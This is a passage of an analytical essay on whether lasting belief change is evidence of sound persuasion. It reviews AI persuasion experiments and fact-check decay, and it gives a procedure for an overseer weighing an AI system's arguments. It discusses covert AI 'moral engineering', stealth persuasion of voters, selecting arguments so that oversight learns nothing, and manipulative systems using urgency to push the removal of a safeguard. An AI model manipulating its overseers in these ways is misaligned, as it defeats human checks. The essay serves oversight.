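Lyu and colleagues' second experiment offers some evidence that the models changed more than people's answers to the dilemmas. It included 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without an AI. Afterwards everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on guns and the torture of terrorists. The duty-based model raised people's duty scores, and people with higher duty scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The researchers suggest that people who think more about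 duties are warier of approving any change that might violate one. But they measured all of this in one session, so they don't know whether the effect on policy views lasted.

Even if the participants did internalise what they heard, it doesn't follow that they were right. In a dilemma where the doctrines conflict, the act can't be both appropriate and inappropriate. If such questions have correct answers, at least one model moved people away from them, yet most of each shift remained after two weeks.

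Suppose that 70% of the shifts towards each doctrine last. Whether duty-based or utilitarian judgements are correct, a shift towards the truth and a shift away from it both have a 0.7 probability of lasting, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Following up every participant would therefore not help anyone decide which doctrine to believe.

The utilitarian shifts seem to have lasted a little better, but this would favour utilitarianism only if we had some independent reason to think that correct moral views outlast mistaken ones. The experiment can't provide that reason, because there is no agreed set of answers to check the participants' moral judgements against.

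The same problem arises for a participant who looks back at her own opinion. Suppose she discussed the dilemmas with the duty-based model and is still convinced two weeks later. If she had talked to the other model instead, she might well be just as convinced of the opposite. Her random assignment to a model has nothing to do with which doctrine is correct, so a process that depends on it this heavily does not track the truth. The argument applies to any question on which one method can produce lasting belief in either answer, whether or not morality is a matter of fact.

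### Could both models have persuaded people fairly?

A defender of these conversations can accept all of this and still say that both models persuaded people legitimately. Philosophers have defended both doctrines for centuries with serious arguments. One model's argument might be that a proposed act uses an innocent person as a means to an end, and the other's that refusing to act would leave five people to die. A listener can understand and weigh both points, and either could change a reasonable person's mind. Similarly, two honest barristers may persuade two juries of opposite conclusions about the same case without deceiving anyone.

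This reply is right about what the experiment rules out. Legitimate persuasion can lead to a false conclusion, so lasting shifts in opposite directions do not show that either model persuaded people unfairly. The shifts undermine durability as evidence of truth, but not by themselves as evidence of legitimacy. To test whether durability is evidence of legitimacy, researchers would need to compare these conversations with manipulative ones and see whether the effects of manipulation faded sooner. Neither of Lyu and colleagues' experiments included a manipulative model.

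The conversations may also not have been entirely fair. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to moral arguments from an AI because it seems to have no agenda of its own. But the researchers had programmed each model to favour one doctrine. Participants who took the model for a neutral adviser had no obvious reason to be cautious, even if they could assess every argument. Lyu and colleagues warn that AI systems could be used for covert "moral engineering". The election experiment was fairer in this respect, because its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

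Each participant also heard only one side, unlike a juror. A more informative experiment would have everyone discuss the dilemmas with both models, in random order, and judge the dilemmas again some weeks later. If people then tended to settle on the same doctrine regardless of which model came first, that would be some evidence that they found its reasons better. If they mostly kept the view defended in their second conversation, their lasting belief would reflect the order of the conversations.

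## Fact-checks and warnings whose effects fade

A belief change can fade even when a good argument produced it. Fact-checks, for example, are usually accurate and set out their evidence openly. Most people who read one come to hold more accurate beliefs, but much of that improvement disappears within weeks.

### Four false claims about COVID-19

During the pandemic, researchers at American, Canadian and British universities tested fact-checks of four false claims: that hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19, that antibiotics did, that the Chinese government had created the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. A random half of the participants read four articles adapted from fact-checking organisations, and the rest read four unrelated articles. Everyone then rated the claims from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

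In the United States and Great Britain, the researchers surveyed the same people again later. The delays in the table run from the midpoint of one survey period to the midpoint of the next.

| Sample | Immediate fall in belief (points) | Fall as a share of belief | Delay | Most that could plausibly remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.23 | 30% | about 5 weeks | 0.055 points (24% of the effect) |
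| Great Britain | 0.25 | 45% | about 8 weeks | 0.087 points (35% of the effect) |
| Canada, first survey | 0.17 | 19% | no follow-up | – |
| Canada, second survey | 0.14 | 16% | no follow-up | – |

By the next survey, the effect was not statistically significant in either country, although the British results suggested a small one. Some participants read the same fact-checks again at that point, and having read them before made no detectable difference to how they responded. The American participants were surveyed again seven months later, and their answers showed no consistent sign of a lasting effect.

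Supporters of President Trump believed the false claims more than his opponents did at the outset, and the fact-checks lowered supporters' belief by more points, so people had not simply resisted the message.

The fact-checks also lowered belief that the Chinese government was covering up the virus's escape from a laboratory, a claim they had not addressed. Belief immediately fell by 0.31 points in the United States and 0.44 in Britain. Most experts rejected the laboratory theory when the researchers designed the surveys, but it later seemed more plausible and remained unresolved. Readers had apparently applied good evidence against a bioweapon to a different question. If this effect also faded, readers lost a change in belief that the evidence had not justified.

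### Fact-checks that lasted longer

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that most of the effects were still apparent more than two weeks later. According to *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023), Porter and Wood questioned people again in three of the countries and could still detect an effect on 11 of 17 issues, with 40% of the original effect remaining.

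The topic alone probably doesn't explain why these effects lasted longer than those in the pandemic experiments. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) also studied the pandemic in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*. In the seven countries where they followed up with participants, 39% of the effect remained after two weeks, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

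Delay may explain much of the difference. Suppose 40% of an effect remains after 14 days. If the effect keeps losing the same proportion every day, about 10% will remain after five weeks and 3% after eight, well within the limits in the table. If it follows the power curve, which drops quickly and then levels off, about 30% will remain after five weeks, which is slightly too high for the American results, and about 25% after eight, which fits the British ones.

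People may also have kept seeing the false claims. The pandemic researchers suggest that the volume of news and misinformation about COVID-19 may have overwhelmed the effects of the fact-checks, but they report no analysis of what people read between surveys.

The choice of comparison group also affects how durable a fact-check appears. In the vaccine experiments, across all ten countries, people who saw a fact-check after the falsehood were more accurate by 0.16 points than people who saw the falsehood alone. Compared with people who saw neither, the improvement was 0.08 points in the seven countries with a follow-up. Only the second comparison was possible two weeks later, because the researchers had by then corrected everyone they had misled. The remaining effect was 0.03 points. Dividing it by 0.16 instead of 0.08 would make the same fact-checks look half as durable.

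Coppock and colleagues' own experiments, on 21 pieces of misinformation from the 2020 American election, first seemed to show much greater durability. In the published article, 66% of the effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 49% and 34%, and withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The old percentages came from an earlier version of the analysis, and a copying mistake in the code had made the two-week result look significant.

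The 34% is also an average over very different cases. Of the six fact-checks the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still had a clear effect, which had hardly faded. It corrected a false report that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents. The other five had no detectable effect by then, though nothing suggests that they were less accurate.

### A warning that worked for a day

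A warning label gives people less to remember than a fact-check does. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus showed 541 Americans 15 news headlines, three of which they had invented. One made Republicans look bad, one made Democrats look bad and one was politically neutral. Some participants had to click through a warning that the story was entirely made up before they could see the headline. Others saw the warning underneath the headline, and the rest saw the warning only after rating the story's accuracy from 1 to 5.

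People who had not yet been warned rated false stories that suited their party 0.63 points higher than those that suited the other side. A warning underneath the story cut this gap to 0.22 points and one beforehand cut it to 0.08, and neither remaining gap differed significantly from zero. The warning beforehand also lowered belief in the false stories that suited people's own party by 1.28 points.

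Two weeks later, 429 people came back and rated the headlines again without warnings. The partisan gap was now about 0.5 points whichever warning they had seen. When asked for a final verdict, people called an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories true, although the researchers had reminded them at the end of the first session that the stories were made up. Every group in the study received a warning at some point, so the study can't show how much of the warnings' effect remained.

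On average, only 40% of people remembered having seen a given false headline in the first survey. Among people warned beforehand, those who were surer they had seen the headline believed it more. They may have remembered the story but not the warning, much as differential decay would predict. About a fifth of participants said they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was impossible, and their belief rose more than other participants' did.

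The researchers attached the warnings only to false stories, so the warnings were true. But the warnings gave people no reason to think a story was false beyond the researchers' word. Once people forgot a warning, they had nothing to help them work out again that the story was false, and they still had their party loyalties.

### What a reminder does

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether forgetting explains the fading. Its five experiments, with 11,759 people, tested inoculation, which warns people about misleading messages and shows them in advance how such messages work. The inoculation was either a text about a petition that wrongly suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet, a game in which players spread fake news, or a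 short video about emotionally manipulative language.

Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Inoculation | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same text again) |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
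| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video again) |
| | | | | 0.26 (video about the threat) |
| | | | | 0.44 (video about the technique) |

For the text and the game, the researchers tested different people at each delay, so dividing one column by another gives only an approximate retention ratio. The video's durability is also less certain than the table suggests, because Maertens and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that its effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. They think quizzing people straight after an inoculation can itself act as a booster, which may be why the video did better in the experiment shown here.

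Two of the booster videos tested the roles of memory and motivation separately. One reminded people how to recognise manipulative language without mentioning the danger, and the other repeated the danger without explaining the technique. The reminder improved people's scores on a memory test and was followed by the largest effect. The warning improved neither memory nor motivation, and the effect was about the same as it would have been without a booster.

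Across all three formats, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. This correlation doesn't show that memory caused the resistance, since attentive people may both remember more and judge misinformation better. The booster results are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the boosters at random.

Boosters are a problem for treating durability as a mark of quality. Suppose that a change "lasts" if at least half of it remains after a month. The climate text would fail this test among people who read it once, who kept just over a third of its effect, but pass among people who read it twice, who kept nearly two-thirds. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant, but both read the same text with the same evidence.

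A dishonest persuader can send reminders too. If the filter salesman sent Daniel a photograph of the brown glass every fortnight, Daniel's belief would probably last longer, but the demonstration would still be worthless. Honest persuaders who want to be remembered also have to send reminders. Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, sent South Africans biweekly fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months and found that people absorbed a substantial amount of the content, which two readings had not achieved in the pandemic experiments.

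### Keeping the verdict or keeping the skill

Suppose Ruth moves to another city and a new neighbour hands her a lab report on the water. She may have forgotten the figure for her old kitchen but remember to look up the legal limit and compare. Or she may remember that her old water was unsafe but not know how to read the new report. An interviewer who asks about the old building would give her credit only in the second case, even though it was in the first that she kept the skill of checking a report.

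*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with an AI teach people to tell real news from fake. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each item with GPT-4o, and judged it again. They then judged new items alone. GPT-4o's instructions were adapted from the original conspiracy experiment. The researchers had already removed the items it misclassified, so it should have been arguing for the right answer.

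With the AI's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When people started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new items, which they judged alone at the end of each session, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of that decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's own judgement in the long run, but the evidence is thin. The experiment had no group that practised without the AI, 38 of the original 105 people dropped out or failed attention checks, and the researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause. At the start of the last session, before anyone had talked to the AI that day, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first. That difference could be due to chance, since the estimate ranges from 15.3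 points lower to 1.7 higher. A safer conclusion is that people showed no sign of having learned to do the task themselves.

The experiment provides less evidence about verdicts on particular items, because Rani and colleagues left items repeated from the previous session out of their analysis of accuracy. Participants may well have remembered that a particular picture was fake. The debunking conversations about conspiracy theories had a similar pattern. Belief in the theory people discussed stayed lower for two months, but a conversation about Charlie Kirk's assassination had no detectable effect on how people later interpreted a different attack.

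The style of the conversation may matter. People whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before that day's help began (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). But the researchers looked at many such features, so some correlations could have appeared by chance. People who were already good at the task may also have led the AI to ask more questions. These correlations are therefore only a reason to run another experiment.

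A lasting skill would be better evidence that someone had understood the reasons than a lasting verdict would, because a skill has to work on cases the persuader never mentioned. But it wouldn't show that the reasons were good. Daniel might buy his own electrodes, test the water in every flat he visits exactly as the salesman taught him, and get the wrong answer whenever the water is clean.

### How little fading proves

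The likelihood ratio can be worked out for a change that fades as well as for one that lasts. Suppose again that 30% of truth-tracking persuasion lasts and 10% of the rest does. A lasting change then has a ratio of 3. For a change that fades, the ratio is:

P(fades | truth-tracking) ÷ P(fades | not truth-tracking) = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

Someone who starts out 50% confident that the persuasion tracked the truth would rise to 75% on learning that the change lasted, but fall only to 44% on learning that it faded. Fading would be strong evidence against an argument only if most good arguments lasted. If 90% of them did, compared with 30% of the rest, good arguments would be about 0.14 times as likely to fade as the rest (0.1 ÷ 0.7). Accurate fact-checks that keep 40% of their effect or less after a few weeks suggest that the real figure is far below 90%.

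Asking people why they changed back would be more useful. Someone who remembers the fact-check and can name a mistake in it has given a reason to doubt it, unlike someone who has forgotten reading it or has since heard the false claim from ten friends.

Sometimes a belief should fade because the facts have changed. The pandemic surveys asked whether a proven coronavirus vaccine existed. The correct answer was no in the summer of 2020, but it was yes by March 2021, when the American participants answered for the last time.

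## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Figures from 0 to 1 are retention ratios or the nearest available estimates. The last column gives another possible reason for each result.

| Case | Was the conclusion true? | Means of persuasion | Delay | What remained | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm students' essays for aid cuts | A policy opinion | Arguing an assigned side | 6 days | About 0.9, with no control group | Unusually low first scores tend to rise |
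| AI against conspiracy theories | Nearly always | Tailored, mostly accurate evidence | 2 months | Nearly all | Little happened to disturb the new belief |
| AI for conspiracy theories | Nearly always false | Fluent mixture of true and false claims | None | Unknown | – |
| Chatbot questioning robbery witnesses | False | Invented details, police authority | 1 week | 0.64 | Repeated test questions also created false memories |
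| Case against the four-day week, then a disclaimer | A policy opinion | Written arguments | 6 weeks | Belief rose by 0.30 standard deviations | Unusually low first scores tend to rise |
| Gas cylinders in the warehouse | False | Explaining a fire | Same session | About five-sixths, after a correction | Readers may have doubted the correction |
| Governor's television advertisements | A choice of candidate | Pleasant images, talk of success | 1 week | None detectable | Such preferences may shift easily anyway |
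| Doorstep conversations in Miami | An attitude | Stories and arguments | 3 months | A substantial part | Voters stated the new view aloud |
| AI on British politics (two projects) | Mixed | Large numbers of claims | 1 month; 5 to 10 months | 0.36 to 0.42; 0.15 | The projects used different topics |
| AI teaching opposed moral doctrines | Opposite conclusions | Moral arguments | 2 weeks | 0.57 and 0.83 | People may have remembered their answers |
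| Fact-checks on COVID-19 | True | Published evidence | 5 to 8 weeks | At most 0.24 to 0.35 | People kept meeting the false claims |

These cases cover all four combinations of truth-tracking and durability introduced with Ruth and Daniel. The conspiracy dialogues are the best example of truth-tracking persuasion whose effect lasted, and the pandemic fact-checks are the best example of truth-tracking persuasion whose effect faded. Persuasion that did not track the truth also had both outcomes. The witnesses' false memories lasted, while the effect of the governor's advertisements, which would have praised his record whatever it was, faded. So whether a change in belief lasts does not settle whether the argument behind it was sound.

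The cases differ in topic, method and delay as well as in whether the belief was true, so counting the rows would not give a likelihood ratio. The moral dilemmas come closest to a fair comparison, since the same kind of AI argued for both doctrines, but nobody can say which doctrine is correct.

### What makes a change of belief last

A larger initial change did not reliably last longer, even though more of it had to wear off. Political advertising faded faster where its first effect was larger, and a teaching experiment found no clear link between the size of a change and how long it lasted. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), Corbett and Tangen had some people discuss a misconception about psychology with an AI that corrected it, while others read a textbook passage or had a neutral conversation with an AI. The correcting AI had the largest immediate effect, but its lead over the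 textbook seemed to shrink over two months. Corbett and Tangen suggested that smooth explanations might have persuaded people without making them think deeply, though they allowed that any single lesson may fade.

In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from 375 participants and found little sign of that shrinkage. The AI's lead was 9.8 points out of 100 at first and 8.2 points after two months, a change well within the range of chance. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI kept about 57% of its effect and the textbook about 47%. The AI's larger effect therefore lasted at least as well as the textbook's smaller one, but not clearly better.

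True claims are only slightly better than false ones at producing large changes in belief. AI systems arguing for conspiracy theories moved people about as much on average as those arguing against them, although arguing against them produced more of the very large shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the number of checkable claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in their persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

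Memory seems to matter more than the size of the initial effect in determining how long a change lasts, as the booster experiments suggested. The effects of lessons in spotting misinformation tend to fade without reminders. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites one effect that dropped from 0.95 to 0.28 standard deviations within a week. With brief reminders, such effects have lasted three months or more, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. People also drift further back toward believing myths after longer delays and in old age. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* links this to poorer memory for the correction.

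True claims are not generally easier to remember than false ones. Most people would remember a glass of brown water longer than a figure in micrograms per litre. A liar can also pick whatever details are most vivid, while an honest persuader is limited to true ones.

Beliefs also last when they explain or support other things a person believes, as the gas cylinders explained the fire. This gives true beliefs some advantage, because facts are consistent with one another and a true belief should fit other true things the person learns later. But a belief lasts because it fits the person's existing opinions, and those may be wrong. False headlines that suited people's own party regained their appeal within two weeks of a warning. A false claim can also fit many true ones, as Daniel's would if his landlord had quietly replaced the old lead pipes.

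Repetition can keep a claim familiar without persuading people much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which AI covertly tried to change voters' views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

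When repetition works, it can work for a wrong answer. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested this by repeating the same pressure on GPT-4o for ten turns after it had made a correct medical decision. Just disagreeing changed its answer most often, in 22.7% of cases, but the model usually changed it back. Insisting on a particular wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but those changes lasted longest and left the model with its lowest final accuracy, 84.1%. Ten turns of pressure on a model are a poor substitute for studying a person over two months.

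One experiment does seem to show that belief in true claims lasts especially well. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested people in the United States, France and South Africa on posts about the 2024 Olympics, and again after the Games. Fact-checks that confirmed true posts produced large, lasting gains in accuracy (0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations), whereas the effects of correcting false claims often fade within weeks. But familiarity may explain much of this difference. After people forget the verdict, a claim still seems truer because it is familiar, which undoes a correction but supports a confirmation. Familiarity would equally support a mistaken confirmation of a false post.

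### When experience corrects mistakes

The best reason to expect true beliefs to outlast false ones is that people keep coming across evidence for the true ones. Another test, a letter from the water company or a plumber's visit will tend to support Ruth's belief that her water contains lead if it does, and to change her mind if it doesn't. This can happen even if nothing about the original persuasion favoured the truth.

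A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each month there is a fixed chance, c, that a person meets evidence good enough to end a false belief, and that true beliefs never meet such evidence. Suppose also that forgetting affects both kinds equally. After n months:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − c)ⁿ

| Chance of a decisive check each month (invented) | Likelihood ratio after 2 months | After 12 months |
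|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 14.6 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.1 |

The number of real checks a belief has survived matters more than how long it has lasted, which is only a rough guide to that number. A commuter tests her belief about which bus goes to the station every morning, so if she still holds it after a year, it is almost certainly right. Hardly anything in ordinary life tests a belief about a secret meeting in 1963 or a stranger's tattoo.

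Acting on a belief can also keep a person from testing it. Once Daniel has fitted a filter, he has less reason to have the water analysed. If he stays healthy, he may credit the filter, though he might have stayed healthy anyway. Later evidence is also sometimes misleading, like the false denials in Nozick's story.

Friends may have a similar influence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked believers whether people close to them agreed with their conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did. But the researchers measured this immediately, before participants had talked it over with the people close to them.

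Corbett and Tangen's data may show experience changing people's beliefs. In the group that had only a neutral conversation, belief in the misconceptions fell by 9.8 points over the next two months, although nobody had corrected those misconceptions. Some people may have looked the claims up after answering questions about them. But the researchers had targeted each person's most strongly held misconception, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that unusually high ratings tend to fall on their own.

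### How far a lasting belief should change a judgement

The effect on a judgement is easy to calculate once the two rates are available. No study has measured them, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that 70% of truth-tracking persuasion lasts two months and 50% of other persuasion does. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. Someone who starts with even odds then has odds of 1.4 to 1 that the persuasion tracked the truth:

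1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 1) ≈ 58%

If the change fades, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%. Other rates give quite different results:

| Truth-tracking persuasion that lasts | Other persuasion that lasts | Probability of truth-tracking if the change lasts | If it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 45% | 67% |

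Equal rates leave the odds unchanged, and in the last row a lasting belief is a reason for doubt. The result also depends on the starting estimate. At a ratio of 1.4, someone who gave the argument only a 10% chance of tracking the truth would raise that to about 13%.

Checking again after four months adds less evidence than the first check did, so it would not justify multiplying by another 1.4. A belief that has lasted two months will probably last two more whether or not it came from good evidence.

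A persuader can also make durability uninformative by selecting arguments for it in advance. Suppose a company tests 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones on volunteers and gives its AI only those whose effects last two months. At the rates above, 70 sound arguments and 50 unsound ones pass, so 58% of the AI's arguments are sound. Assume for simplicity that an argument's effects last equally long for everyone. An overseer who is still convinced after two months has learned nothing about whether the argument was sound, because any of the AI's arguments would have left her convinced. If she multiplies the odds by 1.4 anyway and arrives at 66%, she counts the company's test twice.

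Unsound arguments are often easier to produce, which makes selection more dangerous. If the company had started with 100 sound arguments and 900 unsound ones, 70 sound and 450 unsound ones would have passed, so only 13% of those that passed would be sound. A developer might accidentally do something similar by rewarding a model when users still agree with it weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because records of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model.

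### How studies get durability wrong

Even with reliable rates, a judge needs to know whether a particular change lasted. Attrition is the most familiar of several ways to get this wrong. In the teaching experiment, 88% of the AI group and 92% of the textbook group returned after two months, but only 80% of the neutral group did. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore recalculated the results, assuming that the missing people in any one group held beliefs up to 30 points higher or lower than expected. The AI's advantage over the neutral conversation still shrank in every version, but the decrease ranged from 9.6 to 21.6 points.

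The same experiment shows how leaving out a control group can change the retention ratio. The gap between the AI group and the neutral group shrank from 36.6 to 20.8 points. Only 6 points of this came from people in the AI group returning to their old beliefs, and most of the rest came from the fall in the neutral group. A researcher who tracked only the AI group would have put the retention ratio at about 0.84 instead of 0.57. The higher figure reflects only how much the AI group kept of what it had gained, while the lower one also reflects the neutral group partly catching up.

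Comparing different people at each stage causes a further error. Corbett and Tangen's main comparisons used everyone for the immediate effect but only those who completed every stage for the later effects. That gives a ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.58 when the same people are used throughout. The error is small here, but it could be large if the people who changed their minds most are the ones who drop out.

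People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it, as some may have done with the moral dilemmas. New questions on the same subject would reduce this problem. *Debriefing works* recommends asking separately whether people remember a claim and whether they believe it, since many people remember an event even after deciding it never happened.

Short follow-up intervals make persuasion look more durable than it is, especially if effects fade slowly after a quick early drop. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations meant to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong. After 14 days the retention ratio was 1.02, and the researchers detected no decay. But the effect was only 0.187 points, and the confidence interval for the change included a fall of 0.091, so about half the effect could have been lost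 in two weeks.

### What would make a delayed check informative

The most useful addition would be a group that hears the opposite case, made by the same method. The bunking experiments had such a group but corrected its false beliefs within the session. A follow-up would be easier to justify with harmless, checkable claims, such as whether a small town's bridge opened in 1881 or 1891. The same AI could argue for the true date with some people and the false date with others, and the researchers could explain everything two months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the invented rates of 70% and 50%, they would need about 93 people in each group who changed their minds and returned for the follow-up.

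The result would apply only to that kind of persuader and claim. An AI that invents dates for bridges might be much less convincing about a person's own workplace.

People should also hear the best rebuttal before the final measurement. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak after a second AI corrected the false conspiracy claims. But the researchers had told that AI to rebut false statements, so it had much less to attack in an accurate case. A fairer test would give both sides an equally capable opponent who is free to use any good argument. If, to invent figures again, a belief survives such an opponent in 60% of truth-tracking cases and 20% of the others, survival has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 50% probability to 75%, compared with 58% from waiting alone.

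One way to test whether persuasion depended on hiding something is to tell people who made the argument and how. The debunking conversations passed a version of this test, since they worked about as well when participants knew the AI's aim. They also didn't require high trust in AI. Across three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, but people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points.

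Disclosure can make people dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two treatments suggesting that an AI was biased found it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They also became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Surviving disclosure is therefore a useful test of persuasion, but persuasion may fail it only because people are prejudiced against the source. If a company selected arguments for their lasting effect, people also need to know that, including how many arguments it tried and discarded.

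Finally, the person should restate the reasons and test at least one of them. Ruth could explain that the laboratory's figure was above the legal limit, then send a second sample to another laboratory. Daniel could explain the electrodes just as clearly, so restating the reasons would not by itself distinguish his case from hers. But if he tried the demonstration on bottled mineral water, which also conducts electricity, the water would turn brown too. A person who can't recall the reasons may still have had good ones, and should look them up before giving up the belief.

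### A procedure for an overseer

Suppose Leila oversees an AI system that reviews designs for a chemical plant. The system argues that a pressure-relief valve is too small, although every engineer has approved it. She could proceed like this:

1. Before reading the argument, she writes down how likely she thinks such a fault is, say 10%.
2. After reading it, she writes down her new estimate, say 30%, together with the claims that the conclusion depends on and every objection she can think of.
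3. She asks a colleague, or an AI from another developer, for the best case that the valve is large enough. She also asks the original system to argue that side. If it is equally convincing both ways, she moves back towards 10%.
4. She picks the claim that matters most, perhaps the maximum flow of gas, and has an engineer work it out again from the plant's own measurements.
5. Two weeks later, before rereading anything, she writes down her estimate and her reasons. She then reads her notes and the objections and makes a final estimate.
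6. When the truth comes out, she records it next to her estimates.

The engineer will usually learn most from her calculation, because its result depends on the valve and not on how persuasive the system is. Waiting two weeks can still help her notice that tiredness or a deadline affected her judgement, or that she no longer knows why she agreed. She could eventually use the records to estimate how often this system's sound and unsound arguments leave her convinced, but she would need dozens of cases, and the records would not include faults that never come to light.

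The procedure takes expert time, and the wait may be dangerous if the fault is real. Waiting is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a new valve costs £1 million and leaving a real fault alone would cost £20 million. Replacing the valve then makes sense if the chance of a fault is above 5%. Leila puts the chance at 30%. If, for simplicity, the invented rates above apply to whether the fault is real, her estimate would rise to 37.5% if she were still convinced in two weeks and fall to about 20% if she were not. She would replace the valve either way, so she gains nothing by waiting. If the replacement cost £5 million, the threshold would be 25%, and the result could change her decision.

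When a decision can't wait, Leila can get a rebuttal and a fresh calculation within hours. She can also take a step that is easy to undo, such as running the plant at lower pressure. But she should check the claim of urgency separately, because a deadline also helps a manipulative system by ruling out slower checks. If the system urged her to remove a safeguard, the cautious choice would be to leave it in place until the checks were done.

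### Cooling-off periods

Consumer law uses delay to protect buyers from persuasion. In Britain, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 give people 14 days to cancel most purchases made online or from a salesman in their home. For goods, the period runs from delivery. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers until midnight on the third business day to cancel many sales made at their homes. Under both rules, the buyer doesn't have to give a reason or prove that the seller did anything wrong.

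This helps people who bought because a salesman wouldn't leave, or because they were excited and hadn't compared prices. It also gives them time to show the contract to someone else. Daniel could have returned his filter within the fortnight if a plumber had visited and explained the electrodes.

A cooling-off period helps a buyer much less if he remains convinced. Without the plumber, Daniel would have been just as sure on the fifteenth day and would have kept the filter. His failure to cancel would not have been legal proof that the demonstration was honest. Separate rules against misleading sales practices still apply after the period ends, and they concern what the salesman did, regardless of how long the customer believed him.

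The British regulations also make an exception for urgent repair visits that a customer has requested, since a plumber who has stopped a leak can't take the work back. An overseer faces the same difficulty with decisions she can't reverse. Under the consumer rules, a sale stands unless the buyer acts. For decisions she can reverse, the overseer can improve on this by making her approval of an AI's proposal lapse after two weeks unless she has read the rebuttal and confirmed it.
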